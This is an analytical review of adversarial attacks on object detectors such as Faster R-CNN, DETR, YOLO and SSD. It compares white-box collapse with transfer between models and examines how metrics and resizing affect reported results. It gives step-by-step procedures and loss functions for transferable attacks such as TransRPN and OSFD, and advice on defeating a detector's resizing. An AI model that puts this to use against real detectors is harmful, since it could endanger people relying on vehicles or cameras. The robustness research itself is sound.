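A poorly chosen attack can leave much of a detector's accuracy intact. In an older paper, *Focused Adversarial Attacks*, Cilloni, Walter and Fleming (2022) attacked a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC with ordinary PGD, and its score fell only from 77.8% to 38.8%. They set the step size to the perturbation budget divided by the number of iterations, so the steps could cover the budget exactly once, with no room to correct a wrong step. Each extra iteration also made all the steps smaller, which explains their finding that more than about three to five iterations brought little benefit and sometimes did harm.

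Their own attack follows the same rule but has a different objective, which is to lower the sum of the class scores above a threshold, set at 0.5 for Faster R-CNN. The attack therefore ignores boxes that the detector would discard anyway, and it cut the score to 5.6%. Li, Chen and Hu reached 0.1% on the same dataset with an ordinary classification loss, 20 iterations and steps of a quarter of the budget, so plain PGD can destroy a standard Faster R-CNN's accuracy if the attacker sets it up well.

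### Why mAP can reach zero

A single perturbation can defeat Faster R-CNN on every object in a crowded scene because all of the detector's proposals take their features from the same maps. Corrupting those maps affects every proposal. The objects also don't have to share the perturbation budget, so the pixels on a dog and those on a distant bus can all change by the full 4/255.

Chow and colleagues also built a universal attack, a single fixed perturbation that makes the detector miss objects in any image the attacker adds it to. The perturbation takes time to compute, but the attacker can then apply it to new images almost instantly.

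The scoring rule turns this damage into a number close to zero. The earlier example had two real objects, three detections and an AP of 0.83. Suppose an attack makes the detector miss one of the objects, and that five false boxes now have higher confidence than the one remaining true box. Precision is zero for the first five detections and 1/6 at the sixth, where recall reaches 1/2. It never rises any further, so

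$$\text{AP} = 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.08.$$

The missed object alone would reduce average precision to about 0.5, and five false boxes ranked above both true ones would alone reduce it to 2/7, or 0.29. The two failures together do far more harm than either does alone. If the surviving box again had an overlap of 0.67, COCO's main score would be only 0.03.

More false boxes bring the score closer to zero. With 99 ranked above the true box, AP is 0.5 × 1/100, or 0.005. If the detector returns at most 100 boxes, one more false box pushes the true box off the list and AP falls to zero.

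A detector has many candidates for these false boxes. Cilloni and colleagues point out that RetinaNet considers about 100,000 boxes per image and scores each one for all 80 COCO classes, or 8 million scores in total. For one sample image, 99.98% of the scores were 0.05 or lower. An attack needs to raise only a tiny fraction of these low scores above those of the real objects to fill a list of 100 detections.

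An attack can bring mAP to almost zero without succeeding on every object. COCO's code ranks all detections of a class by confidence in one list across the test images, so confident false boxes in one image lower the precision measured for true boxes in another. For example, a detector might still find 50 of the 1,000 buses in a test set after an attack. If the attack only made the detector miss the other buses, the AP for buses is about 5%. If it also produced 10,000 false bus boxes with higher confidence than the 50 true ones, precision never rises above 0.5%, and AP is about 0.03%.

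### Missed objects and false boxes

Li, Chen and Hu used COCO's analysis tool to break down the errors of Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR before and after their classification attack. In all three detectors, the attack mainly caused missed objects and false boxes on background. It caused less confusion between classes, such as labelling a bus as a truck, even though it used only the classification loss. This makes sense for Faster R-CNN because "background" is one of its classes, so raising the classification loss can make it label an object as background or an empty region as an object.

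The breakdown probably describes models that still found some objects under attack, because Li, Chen and Hu used adversarially trained detectors by default in this part of their work. A standard detector may make a different mix of errors. COCO's tool removes one type of error after another and credits each with the resulting rise in the score. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) note in *TIDE*, a toolbox for diagnosing detection errors, that this doesn't isolate how much each type contributes.

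In the attacked example, the order of correction strongly affects how much of the lost AP each type of error accounts for. AP starts at 0.08. Deleting the five false boxes first raises it to 0.5, and restoring the missed object then raises it to 1, so the false boxes account for 0.42 and the missed object for 0.5. Correcting the missed object first, by leaving it out of the count of real objects, raises AP only to 1/6, or about 0.17, and deleting the false boxes then adds the remaining 0.83. The missed object therefore accounts for about half of the lost AP in the first order and less than a tenth in the second. COCO's tool corrects background errors before missed objects.

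Standard detectors also miss real objects and report false ones when attacked. Chen and colleagues counted the objects that Faster R-CNN reported after an attack and found many false ones, especially riders and motorcycles. Either error can produce the same low mAP, but the dangers differ for a self-driving car, which may brake for a motorcycle that isn't there or fail to brake for one that is.

Recall gives another way to separate missed objects from false boxes. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked DETR on COCO using only its classification loss, with a perturbation limit of 10/255 and ten iterations. Its mAP fell from 42.0% to 9.5%, and its average recall fell from 57.4% to 20.9%. Precision can't be higher than 1, so mAP can't be much higher than average recall. If the attack had only made DETR miss objects and every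 remaining box had been correct, mAP could have been about 21%. It was less than half that, so false or badly ranked boxes must also have lowered it considerably.

### Attacks on box positions

Li, Chen and Hu's regression attack leaves some detectors with more accuracy than the classification attack does. The table shows the results of both attacks on COCO at the same perturbation budget of 4/255.

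| Detector | mAP, classification (%) | mAP, regression (%) | AP50, classification (%) | AP50, regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| DN-DETR | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 6.4 |

Most of the remaining accuracy is on large objects. Under the regression attack, FCOS scores 4.0% on large objects and 0.0% on small ones, and DN-DETR scores 5.1% and 0.3%. Part of the reason is probably that shifting a predicted box by the same distance reduces its overlap less when the object is larger. A 20-pixel shift cuts the overlap to 0.67 for a 100-pixel object, but only to 0.90 for a 400-pixel one.

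FCOS and SSD kept more accuracy when the attacker targeted box regression, the weaker objective, but Faster R-CNN did not. Faster R-CNN's two stages may be the reason, since an attack on the boxes can also move its proposals, which FCOS and SSD don't have. The results fit this explanation, but Li, Chen and Hu didn't test it, and the differences are only a few points.

### Attacks on detection transformers

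Attacks built around anchors or non-maximum suppression don't apply directly to detection transformers, but attacks that use the transformer's own gradients work very well. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, tested twelve of these detectors on COCO with an attack called AFOG, using a budget of 8/255 and ten iterations. AFOG is a form of PGD that also learns a map, which strengthens the perturbation in some parts of the image and weakens it in others. The attack updates the map and the perturbation at every iteration. On average, the map made the attack about 15% more effective. When AFOG failed, it was most often because the detector still found the main subject of the photograph, such as a person.

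Jayasundara and colleagues chose an unusual target inside the network. A transformer's encoder takes the backbone's feature map and updates each cell with information from other cells. In DETR, the update for cell $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_s A_{ts} v_s,$$

where $v_s$ is the information from cell $s$ and the attention weights $A_{ts}$ add up to 1. A cell on a dog's ear might give most of its weight to other cells on the dog. The encoder gets these weights from raw scores by a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares of a whole.

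The attack first runs the detector on the clean image to find the cells inside boxes with a confidence above 0.5. It then uses PGD to push the raw scores of those cells towards a fixed target. The loss is the squared distance from this target and does not depend on the detector's final output. In the version called dispersion, the target scores are all zero. Reaching them would make all the weights equal, so every cell on an object would receive the same average of the whole image.

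This attack left DETR with 0.97% accuracy, compared with 4.1% for AFOG at the same budget and iteration count. Three other targets were also effective: reversing the order of the scores left 1.28%, moving the highest score to the least relevant cell left 2.48%, and shuffling the scores left 2.58%. Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the perturbation passes through the backbone before reaching the encoder and so changes the features as well as the attention weights. Corrupting the attention weights while keeping the features clean would test whether the weakness is in the attention or the features.

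Which attack is strongest depends on the detector. Yahn and colleagues also tried vanishing and fabrication versions of AFOG. The table shows the mAP of five of their detectors under each attack. It includes the dispersion attack where Jayasundara and colleagues tested the same model. EVA here is a DINO with a very large backbone, and AlignDETR and DETA are also based on DETR.

| Detector | Clean (%) | AFOG (%) | Vanishing (%) | Fabrication (%) | Dispersion (%) |
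|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 0.97 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 4.73 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 11.56 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | |

Jayasundara and colleagues present their attack as the new state of the art on seven of eight transformers, but compare it only with the general form of AFOG. AFOG's vanishing form does more damage than dispersion on all six DINO-based models they tested, including EVA. Dispersion is stronger on the two original DETR models. On DINO with Swin-L, reversing the scores does more damage than either and leaves 1.44%.

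### Comparing architectures near zero

In white-box tests, a suitable attack defeats standard detectors whether they use proposals, anchors, direct prediction or attention. Size doesn't protect them either, as EVA fails despite having more than a billion parameters.

These results give little evidence of which design is more robust. In Li, Chen and Hu's test, both detectors lost about 40 points, leaving Faster R-CNN at 0.0% and FCOS at 0.5%. If one detector collapsed at a budget of 1/255 and another at 3/255, the second would be harder to attack, but a test at 4/255 would put both near zero. To rank them, researchers would have to attack both at several smaller budgets, with a step size suited to each budget.

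A detector may keep more accuracy than others only because the attack was poorly suited to it. Under the general AFOG attack, DETA scores 25.6% and looks about six times as robust as DETR, but under the vanishing attack it scores lower than DETR. Across the twelve detectors that Yahn and colleagues tested, scores under the general attack range from 3.8% to 25.6%. Taking each detector's lowest score across the three forms of AFOG narrows the range to between 0.9% and 5.1%. The ResNet-101 version of DETR ranks highest on this measure, but a dispersion attack cuts its score to 0.93%.

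The same caution applies to Nazeri and colleagues' 9.5% for DETR. Li, Chen and Hu left DN-DETR with 0.1% on less than half the budget, also by attacking the classification loss. The two models aren't identical, but Nazeri and colleagues ran half as many iterations and took steps of about three-quarters of the budget, so their figure may owe more to the attack than to the detector. (An even larger step lowered it to 7.0%, so coarse steps can't be the whole story.)

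Chen and colleagues' six detectors provide only weak evidence about how the backbone affects accuracy under attack. Faster R-CNN keeps 0.18% with ResNet-50, 0.17% with the deeper ResNet-101 and 1.5% with Swin-T, a small transformer backbone. But RetinaNet with PVT, another transformer backbone, keeps only 0.04%, so transformers have no general advantage among these detectors.

White-box scores are also a poor guide to a detector's robustness when the attacker doesn't have the model. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compared detectors under both conditions on 500 COCO images and found no correlation between white-box and black-box robustness.

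## The case that the damage stays with the attacked model

The near-total collapses in accuracy reported so far all came from attackers who had the target detector's weights. Someone attacking a shop's camera or a delivery robot usually doesn't have them, so they have to compute the perturbation on another detector and hope the damage transfers. With ordinary attacks, most of the damage doesn't transfer, sometimes not even to another version of the same design.

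A rough calculation shows why. PGD moves each colour value according to the sign of the source detector's gradient, $g_i$. If the target detector's gradient at the same value is $h_i$, a step of size $\alpha$ raises the target's loss by about

$$\alpha \sum_i h_i \, \text{sign}(g_i).$$

If the two gradients have the same sign everywhere, this equals $\alpha \sum_i |h_i|$, the full white-box effect. If the signs agree at only a share $q$ of the values, and agreement is no more common where the gradients are large, the rise is only $2q - 1$ times as big. Agreement at 60% of the values gives a fifth of the white-box effect, and agreement at half of them gives nothing. Gradients depend on a network's weights, which differ between separately trained networks. But the full effect is so large that even a fifth of it may do serious damage.

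### From ResNet-50 to MobileNet

Lei and colleagues tested transfer between two versions of Faster R-CNN, one with a ResNet-50 backbone and one with a MobileNet backbone. PyTorch describes its MobileNet version as five times faster on an ordinary processor. The researchers drew 500 random images from COCO's validation set and computed the perturbations on the ResNet-50 detector, with a budget of 16/255, steps of 2/255 and ten iterations. They then ran both detectors on the altered images.

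| | ResNet-50, source (%) | MobileNet, target (%) | Relative drop, source | Relative drop, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 33.51 | 53.74 | | |
| PGD | 0.02 | 45.03 | 99.9% | 16% |
| U-ScorePGD | 0.02 | 43.31 | 99.9% | 19% |

PGD destroyed the source detector's accuracy but lowered the target's by less than 9 points. The attack's budget was four times what Li, Chen and Hu needed to reduce a standard Faster R-CNN's accuracy to zero.

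U-ScorePGD is Lei and colleagues' own attempt at better transfer. It borrows a classifier from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Some of them use a classifier trained on noisy images to steer the result towards a chosen class. At each iteration, U-ScorePGD makes a noisy copy of the current image $x'$,

$$\tilde{x} = a x' + s z,$$

where $z$ is fresh random noise and the constants $a$ and $s$ set how strong it is. PGD then climbs a combined loss,

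$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(x', y) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the noise-trained classifier gives to the true label. The second term grows as that classifier becomes less sure of the right answer. The idea is that a perturbation which still works under noise should depend less on the quirks of one source model. The noise has to be light. At higher levels it drowned the perturbation, and the second term stopped changing during the attack.

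On the MobileNet detector this gained just 1.72 points over plain PGD. The classifier was trained on ImageNet and gives one label to a whole picture, whereas a COCO photograph has several objects from a different list of classes. Lei and colleagues expect the classifier to transfer as a general image classifier, but don't explain which label they attacked when a photograph had several objects. They also note that the combined loss sometimes gets stuck because one of its terms is easier to raise than the other. The small gain may therefore reflect a poor fit between the method and detection more than any robustness in the target.

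### Two columns that don't fit one metric

The clean scores in this experiment are strange because the lighter detector beats the heavier one by 20 points, while published scores for these models put the heavier one ahead. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn* gives a COCO mAP of 37.0% for the ResNet-50 version, 46.7% for an improved "v2", and 32.8% for the MobileNet version. The v2 model may be the right comparison, because PyTorch's *fasterrcnn_resnet50_fpn_v2* page attributes it to the same paper that Lei and colleagues cite for their ResNet-50 detector. PyUp's *Object Detection*, a copy of PyTorch's release notes, lists an AP50 of 52.5% for the MobileNet version.

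Assuming that Lei and colleagues used PyTorch's models, their MobileNet column is almost certainly AP50. Its clean score of 53.74% is 21 points above the published mAP but only about 1 point above the published AP50, a difference that could easily come from choosing 500 images at random. The ResNet-50 column's clean score is 20 points lower, which is too low for AP50. AP50 is never lower than mAP, so it should be at least 37% for that detector, and probably close to 60%. So the two columns, as labelled, use different metrics, and the gap between them isn't evidence that the lighter detector is more accurate.

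The two clean scores, 33.51% and 53.74%, are each about 2% above the *MobileNet* detector's published mAP and AP50. This may be a coincidence, or the clean row may give the same detector's score in two metrics. The attacked scores, 0.02% and 45.03%, can't be one detector's mAP and AP50. COCO's mAP is the average of ten figures, one of which is AP50, so AP50 can be at most ten times the mAP, and 45.03% is far more than ten times 0.02%.

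The source detector lost far more accuracy than the target, even if the two were scored with different metrics. If 0.02% is an mAP, the source detector's AP50 was at most 0.2%, against 45.03% for the target. The gap between relative drops of 99.9% and 16% is also far too wide for the choice of metric to explain. The 16% figure is less certain, because slightly shifted boxes lower mAP before they lower AP50, so MobileNet may have lost much more than 16% of its mAP.

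### One pair of models, in one direction

Lei and colleagues didn't test random noise with the same budget, so part of MobileNet's loss may be what any distortion of that size would cause. In Jayasundara and colleagues' tests, random noise with half the budget made DETR lose about 5% of its accuracy and DINO about 1%. If noise at 16/255 reduces the MobileNet detector's accuracy by a few per cent, even less of the damage transferred, which strengthens the case for weak transfer.

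The sample is also small for comparing attacks. At COCO's average of 7.7 objects per image, 500 images contain about 3,900 objects, or 48 per class on average, and rare classes have far fewer. A few toasters and hair dryers could account for much of the 1.72-point gap between PGD and U-ScorePGD.

Most importantly, this is one pair of models tested in one direction, and direction can matter a great deal. In their second TOG paper, Chow and colleagues computed untargeted attacks on five detectors and tested each set of attacked images on all five, using PASCAL VOC, a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and ten iterations. The table gives the relative drop in mAP, calculated from their scores.

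| Source | YOLOv3, Darknet | YOLOv3, MobileNet | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 99% | 16% | 4% | 7% | 18% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 11% | 99% | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| SSD300 | 32% | 40% | 99% | 51% | 25% |
| SSD512 | 33% | 36% | 24% | 99% | 47% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 5% | 0.4% | 2% | 96% |

Perturbations from SSD512 cut Faster R-CNN's accuracy by 47%, while perturbations from Faster R-CNN cut SSD512's by 2%, so measuring transfer in one direction doesn't show how strong it is in the other. Lei and colleagues' 16% therefore can't represent detectors in general, and it may not even hold for the reverse attack, from MobileNet to ResNet-50.

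Faster R-CNN is the poorest of the five detectors as a source for TOG. The TOG perturbations computed on it lowered no other detector's accuracy by more than 4 points. Chow and colleagues also computed three older attacks on Faster R-CNN. The attack on the RPN by Li, Tian and colleagues lowered the other four detectors' accuracy by at most 3 points, and so did DAG. UEA, which trains a separate network to produce perturbations that corrupt the backbone's features, cut their accuracy by 38% to 56%. It also alters images far more visibly. Its largest change to a colour value is about 87/255, some eleven times TOG's, and Chow and colleagues attribute its better transfer to this heavier distortion. For an attacker who has only a Faster R-CNN, the damage therefore stays mostly with that model under some attacks but not all. The two SSD models are much better sources. Their TOG perturbations cut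 every other detector's accuracy by 24% to 51%, although TOG includes no step meant to improve transfer.

### Two versions of YOLOv3

Attacks should transfer most easily between two detectors of the same design. Winter and colleagues checked this with YOLOv3. They computed all the TOG attacks on the version in TOG's code and tested the images on the version in MMDetection, a library of ready-made detectors. They measured mAP on PASCAL VOC at an overlap threshold of 0.50.

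| Attack | Source version (%) | MMDetection version (%) | Relative drop, source | Relative drop, MMDetection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 | | |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 | 98% | 22% |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 | 53% | 10% |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 | 78% | 12% |
| Mislabelling, second-ranked class | 20.53 | 70.24 | 74% | 7% |
| Mislabelling, last-ranked class | 16.44 | 69.68 | 79% | 8% |

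The untargeted attack transfers better than the more specific ones, but the second YOLOv3 still keeps nearly four-fifths of its accuracy under it. One plausible reason for the difference between attacks is that an attack that raises the whole loss can succeed by causing any kind of error, while a mislabelling attack has to push the target towards one particular wrong class.

Winter and colleagues describe these as two implementations of "the exact same model". The implementations share a design, but their weights may differ. A network's final weights depend on its training images, the order of those images and its random starting weights, so two YOLOv3 models can reach similar accuracy with quite different filters. The calculation at the start of this section then applies to them as it would to any two networks.

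Implementations also prepare images differently before the first layer. Chow and colleagues pad each image to keep its proportions and run their main YOLOv3 attack at 416 by 416 pixels. Another implementation may stretch the image, pad it on different sides or work at a different size. Any of these differences shifts the perturbation relative to the grid on which the convolutions operate, or rescales the perturbation.

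Winter and colleagues didn't separate these causes, so the difference between the 98% and 22% drops could come from the weights, the preparation or both. Loading the same weights into both libraries would isolate the effect of preparation, and training the same design twice in one library would show how much the weights matter.

### How resizing breaks a perturbation

Resizing alone can undo most of an attack's damage, even when the detector and its weights stay the same. Winter and colleagues ran AFOG, the attack with a learned map, on DETR with a budget of 30/255. AFOG resizes each photograph before perturbing it. DETR's clean score in their benchmark is 80.3%, and it scored 13.23% on the attacked copies, a relative drop of 84%. When Winter and colleagues resized those copies back to the photographs' original dimensions, DETR scored 66.56%, a relative drop of 17%.

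This matters in practice because someone who uploads a picture usually controls only the file, and the detector makes its own resized copy. PyTorch's Faster R-CNN, for example, rescales every image by default so that the shorter side is 800 pixels, unless that would make the longer side exceed 1,333.

Shrinking an image merges neighbouring pixels. Suppose an attack changes four pixels in a row by +8, −8, +8 and −8. Halving the width by averaging each pair leaves changes of 0 and 0. If the changes are +8, +8, −8 and −8, the same averaging leaves +8 and −8. Most of a photograph's content varies slowly from pixel to pixel, so it survives shrinking fairly well. PGD sets the sign of the change to each colour value separately, without favouring smooth patterns.

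PyTorch's resizing rule enlarges a 500 by 375 pixel photograph by a factor of 2.13. Shrinking it back averages about 4.6 attacked pixels into each final one. If the signs of the changes to those pixels were unrelated, averaging would reduce the typical change to about 47% of its original size, so a budget of 30/255 would shrink to about 14/255. Enlarging the image again wouldn't restore what was lost. But 14/255 is still more than the 8/255 that was enough for AFOG to ruin DETR on COCO, so the smaller perturbation probably doesn't explain the recovery by itself. Much of the attack's power must have been in the fine detail that resizing removed.

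*The Scissors Effect* (2026), a study of attacks that resize the image while computing the perturbation, supports this account. It compares resizing, which blurs fine detail, with shifting the image sideways, which preserves it. When the source was a hardened model, resizing reduced transfer by 9.7 percentage points and shifting by only 2.3. Bicubic interpolation, a resizing method that blurs less, roughly halved that loss. With a standard source model, resizing increased transfer by 4.4 points, perhaps because the attack had to find coarser patterns that survive it. These experiments don't measure what happens to a finished perturbation, but they suggest that fine detail is what resizing affects.

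Chow and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN at 600 by 600 pixels, then resized the altered images to other sizes and ran the same detector on them.

| Image size | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP (%) | 65.33 | 67.85 | 68.00 | 67.37 | 67.91 | 67.76 |
| TOG (%) | 50.15 | 29.50 | 15.07 | 2.64 | 6.84 | 3.86 |
| DAG (%) | 62.89 | 59.82 | 46.58 | 2.84 | 30.96 | 13.75 |
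| Attack on the RPN (%) | 58.45 | 54.32 | 56.96 | 4.78 | 53.21 | 50.12 |

TOG weakens a lot when the image shrinks and very little when it grows, as one would expect if the damage depends on fine detail. At half size its relative drop is 23%, not far from AFOG's 17% after resizing. DAG and the attack on the RPN make smaller changes and are more fragile. Enlarging the image from 600 to 700 pixels restores most of the accuracy that the RPN attack removed.

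Resizing is therefore not a reliable defence. A Faster R-CNN that enlarges TOG's images to 800 pixels still scores under 4%, and on YOLOv3 with a Darknet backbone, modestly enlarging or shrinking the images left between 11% and 25% of a clean score of about 83%. However, Chow and colleagues chose the resizing method that best preserved the perturbation, which favours the attack. The method copies existing pixel values instead of averaging them.

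An attacker who knows how the detector prepares its images can avoid the problem by including the resizing in the forward pass and carrying the gradient back through it to the pixels of the original file. PyTorch's Faster R-CNN makes this easy because it resizes images inside the model. AFOG's collapse shows how brittle a perturbation can be when the attacker optimises the wrong copy of the image. It does not show that white-box attacks fail outside the laboratory.

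### Attacks that weren't built to transfer

Anyone who thinks transfer is a serious threat can reply that PGD, TOG and AFOG are designed to defeat the model the attacker has access to. Winter and colleagues largely agree. They left TOG and AFOG out of their main benchmark because the attacks were fragile and transferred poorly, and they note that early work concentrated on white-box success and that the AFOG paper doesn't focus on transfer. Yahn and colleagues themselves classify AFOG as an attack that works directly on its victim. TOG is less clear-cut because Chow and colleagues' first paper included a universal perturbation specifically for attacking detectors they couldn't access. But Winter and colleagues' YOLOv3 test covers the other forms of TOG.

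The reply is a good answer to any claim that detectors are safe as long as their weights stay secret. TOG's weak result on the second YOLOv3 is only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do to it, and OSFD, an attack designed to transfer, does far more damage to several detectors in the same benchmark. But designing an attack to transfer doesn't guarantee that it will. Yahn and colleagues cite a test in which EBAD, which combines several source models, left a DETR with 34.9% even though the perturbations came from another DETR.

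Despite this reply, white-box scores still don't show what an outsider can do. Whatever the attack's purpose, no one could have predicted the 45.03% for MobileNet from the 0.02% for Lei and colleagues' ResNet-50 detector.

The purpose of the attack can't fully explain the weak transfer either, because plain PGD often transfers well between classifiers. With the same budget, step size and number of iterations, Lei and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on a ResNet-50 classifier and fooled four other classifiers on 69% to 84% of images. U-ScorePGD raised this to between 82% and 90%. All four were ResNets or wider versions of them, so their similar architecture probably helped. Between two transformer classifiers of different designs, ViT-B and Swin-B, PGD succeeded on only 46% of images. Scoring also differs between the two tasks, since fooling a classifier takes one wrong label, while a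 large fall in a detector's mAP takes errors on many objects across many classes. Lei and colleagues' experiments can't separate these explanations, because their two detectors have different backbones and their classifier tests don't involve detection.

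## The case that well-designed attacks transfer widely

Plain PGD can raise the source detector's loss by exploiting weaknesses that only that network has. On this view, Lei and colleagues saw little transfer because PGD fitted its perturbation too closely to their ResNet-50 detector. An attack on something detectors share should do more damage to other detectors. Several groups built such attacks between 2018 and 2024, and the best removes over 90% of the accuracy of some detectors whose gradients it never uses.

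### Attacking features instead of outputs

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) introduced UEA, an early attack designed to transfer. Because most detectors are built on a feature network, UEA uses a loss on the features as well as on the labels. It transferred best in Chow and colleagues' tests, but they credited its success to heavy distortion, so it is unclear whether attacking features helps at all.

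A cleaner test came from Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*. They took the 2018 attack on the RPN, which lowers objectness scores and distorts box adjustments, and gave it a new objective. TransRPN works as follows:

1. Run the clean image through the source network and store three of its feature maps.
2. Run the altered image through the same network and take the same three maps.
3. Measure how similar the two sets are.
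4. Move each colour value by one unit in the direction that makes them less similar.
5. Repeat up to 20 times, within a budget of 15/255.

The similarity is

$$L_f = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{f_i \cdot f'_i}{\|f_i\| \, \|f'_i\|},$$

where $f_i$ is a feature map of the clean image and $f'_i$ the same map for the altered one. It equals 1 when the maps have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. Each step also carries over half of the previous direction, a technique called momentum, which keeps the attack from changing course at every small bump in the loss.

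Li, Chang and colleagues chose the RPN as their source because SSD and YOLO predict boxes in much the same way, so they expected both to share its weaknesses. Despite its name, TransRPN attacks three feature maps inside the backbone, before the layers that score anchors, so its results provide little evidence about proposals themselves.

The table compares the new objective with the two old ones, using an RPN with a ResNet-50 backbone as the source. The scores are AP50 on 1,000 COCO images. The first row is the Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone as the source.

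| Target | Clean (%) | Random noise (%) | Objectness loss (%) | Box loss (%) | Feature loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 58 | 55 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 62 | 60 | 46 | 34 | 2 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 47 | 45 | 40 | 38 | 6 |
| SSD, VGG16 | 41 | 39 | 39 | 37 | 21 |
| SSD, ResNet-50 | 42 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 31 |

This comparison is the best evidence that ordinary attacks overfit. The source, budget and optimiser stay the same, and all three objectives nearly destroy the first detector's accuracy. But the objectness loss harms neither SSD more than random noise does, while the feature loss halves the accuracy of one of them. Adding the objectness loss to the feature loss makes transfer worse. The ResNet-101 detector then keeps 14% instead of 2%, although the first detector still falls to zero.

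Even so, the SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone kept almost three-quarters of its accuracy. The older VGG16 network was a better source. Using it, TransRPN cut the same SSD to 16% and also seriously damaged detectors with MobileNet backbones.

TransRPN's results also cast doubt on the idea that UEA succeeded through heavy distortion alone. On PASCAL VOC, Li, Chang and colleagues transferred attacks from a Faster R-CNN to an SSD, both with VGG16 backbones. The SSD scored 68% on clean images, 64% under DAG, 26% under TransRPN and 20% under UEA. UEA's largest pixel change in Chow and colleagues' tests was almost six times TransRPN's budget, so the extra distortion did little additional damage.

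Some perturbations are harder to break than AFOG's. When Li, Chang and colleagues randomly shrank the attacked images to as little as 75% of their size and padded the edges, the detectors recovered only slightly. They also report zero accuracy on Detectron2, but this is another ordinary transfer test and not a successful attack on a closed service. Although they describe Detectron2 as a real-world API, it is an open-source library, and the model they chose from it has a ResNet-50 backbone.

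### Attacking the relevance map

A year before TransRPN, *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) focused on a different similarity between detectors, their relevance maps. A relevance map shows how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. When three detectors find the same stop sign, their maps look alike, with most of the relevance on the sign. The attack, RAD, tries to disrupt this map in one detector, on the theory that the same perturbation will disrupt it in others.

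To compute the map, RAD takes the 20 most confident class outputs and works backwards through the network. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For layers with only positive values, unit $n$ receives

$$R_n = \sum_m \frac{a_n w^+_{nm}}{\sum_{n'} a_{n'} w^+_{n'm}} R_m,$$

where $a_n$ is its output, $w^+_{nm}$ the positive part of its connection to unit $m$ in the next layer, and $R_m$ the relevance of that unit. If a unit with a relevance of 1 has two inputs that contribute 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. Once the relevance reaches the pixels, RAD computes how each pixel affects the map and changes the image to suppress it. It averages the gradients from several copies of the image, each half as bright as the last, so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel values.

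The attack used the same budget, step length and number of iterations as Lei and colleagues' PGD. With YOLOv3 as the source model, it cut the accuracy of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNeXt-101 backbone from 40.7% to 17.0% on COCO, a relative drop of 58%.

The attack accounts for only part of that drop, because RAD also shrinks the images first. When Chen, He and colleagues shrank the images and added only random noise, the same detector's accuracy fell to 31.6%. Measured from that baseline, the drop is 46%.

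Targeting relevance accounts for only part of RAD's headline result. Without the darker copies, RAD left the Faster R-CNN with 20.5%, so the copies account for 3.5 points of the drop. DAG, which attacks class scores directly, left it with 23.4% once Chen, He and colleagues gave it RAD's larger updates. DAG therefore transferred poorly in older tests partly because it changed images so little.

According to the paper's abstract, RAD more than halves the mAP of all eight target detectors, but the results show this for only six. The Hybrid Task Cascade, a relative of Faster R-CNN, loses 49%, and EfficientDet, the most accurate of the eight, loses 35%. The damage also depends on the source detector. When RAD was computed on a Mask R-CNN, it left the Faster R-CNN with 26.5%, although these two detectors have the same type of backbone and YOLOv3 has a different one.

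### Distorting features while moving the image

The most effective of these attacks is OSFD, which Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*. A detector's backbone responds strongly where there is an object and weakly elsewhere, and the head uses the strong responses to place its boxes. OSFD weakens these responses and strengthens those just around the object, so the head misses the object and often draws false boxes beside it.

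Each of its 200 steps has the same form:

1. Randomly rotate or resize the altered image, then blur it.
2. Pass the result through the source's backbone.
3. Compare its features with those of the original image, multiplied by 3.
4. Change the pixels, within the budget, to increase the difference.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OSFD}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_j \left( F_{ij}(T(x')) - k F_{ij}(x) \right)^2,$$

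where $F_{ij}$ is value $j$ in the features from stage $i$ of the backbone, $N_i$ the number of such values, $T$ the random transformation and $k$ the factor of 3.

This weakens one area and strengthens another because the attack increases the difference between each altered value and three times its clean value. If a cell on an object has a value of 10 in the clean image and still about 10 in the altered one, the attack compares it with 30 and pushes it down. If rotation moves part of the object over a cell just outside it, that cell's value might rise from 2 to 9. The attack compares the 9 with 6 and pushes it up. Without the transformation, nearly every value would be below three times its clean value, so the attack would push everything down.

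The rotation is at most 7 degrees, around a point near the centre of an object or of the image. The resizing enlarges the image by up to 10%, depending on the object's size. OSFD therefore requires the rough locations of the objects, which an attacker can easily see.

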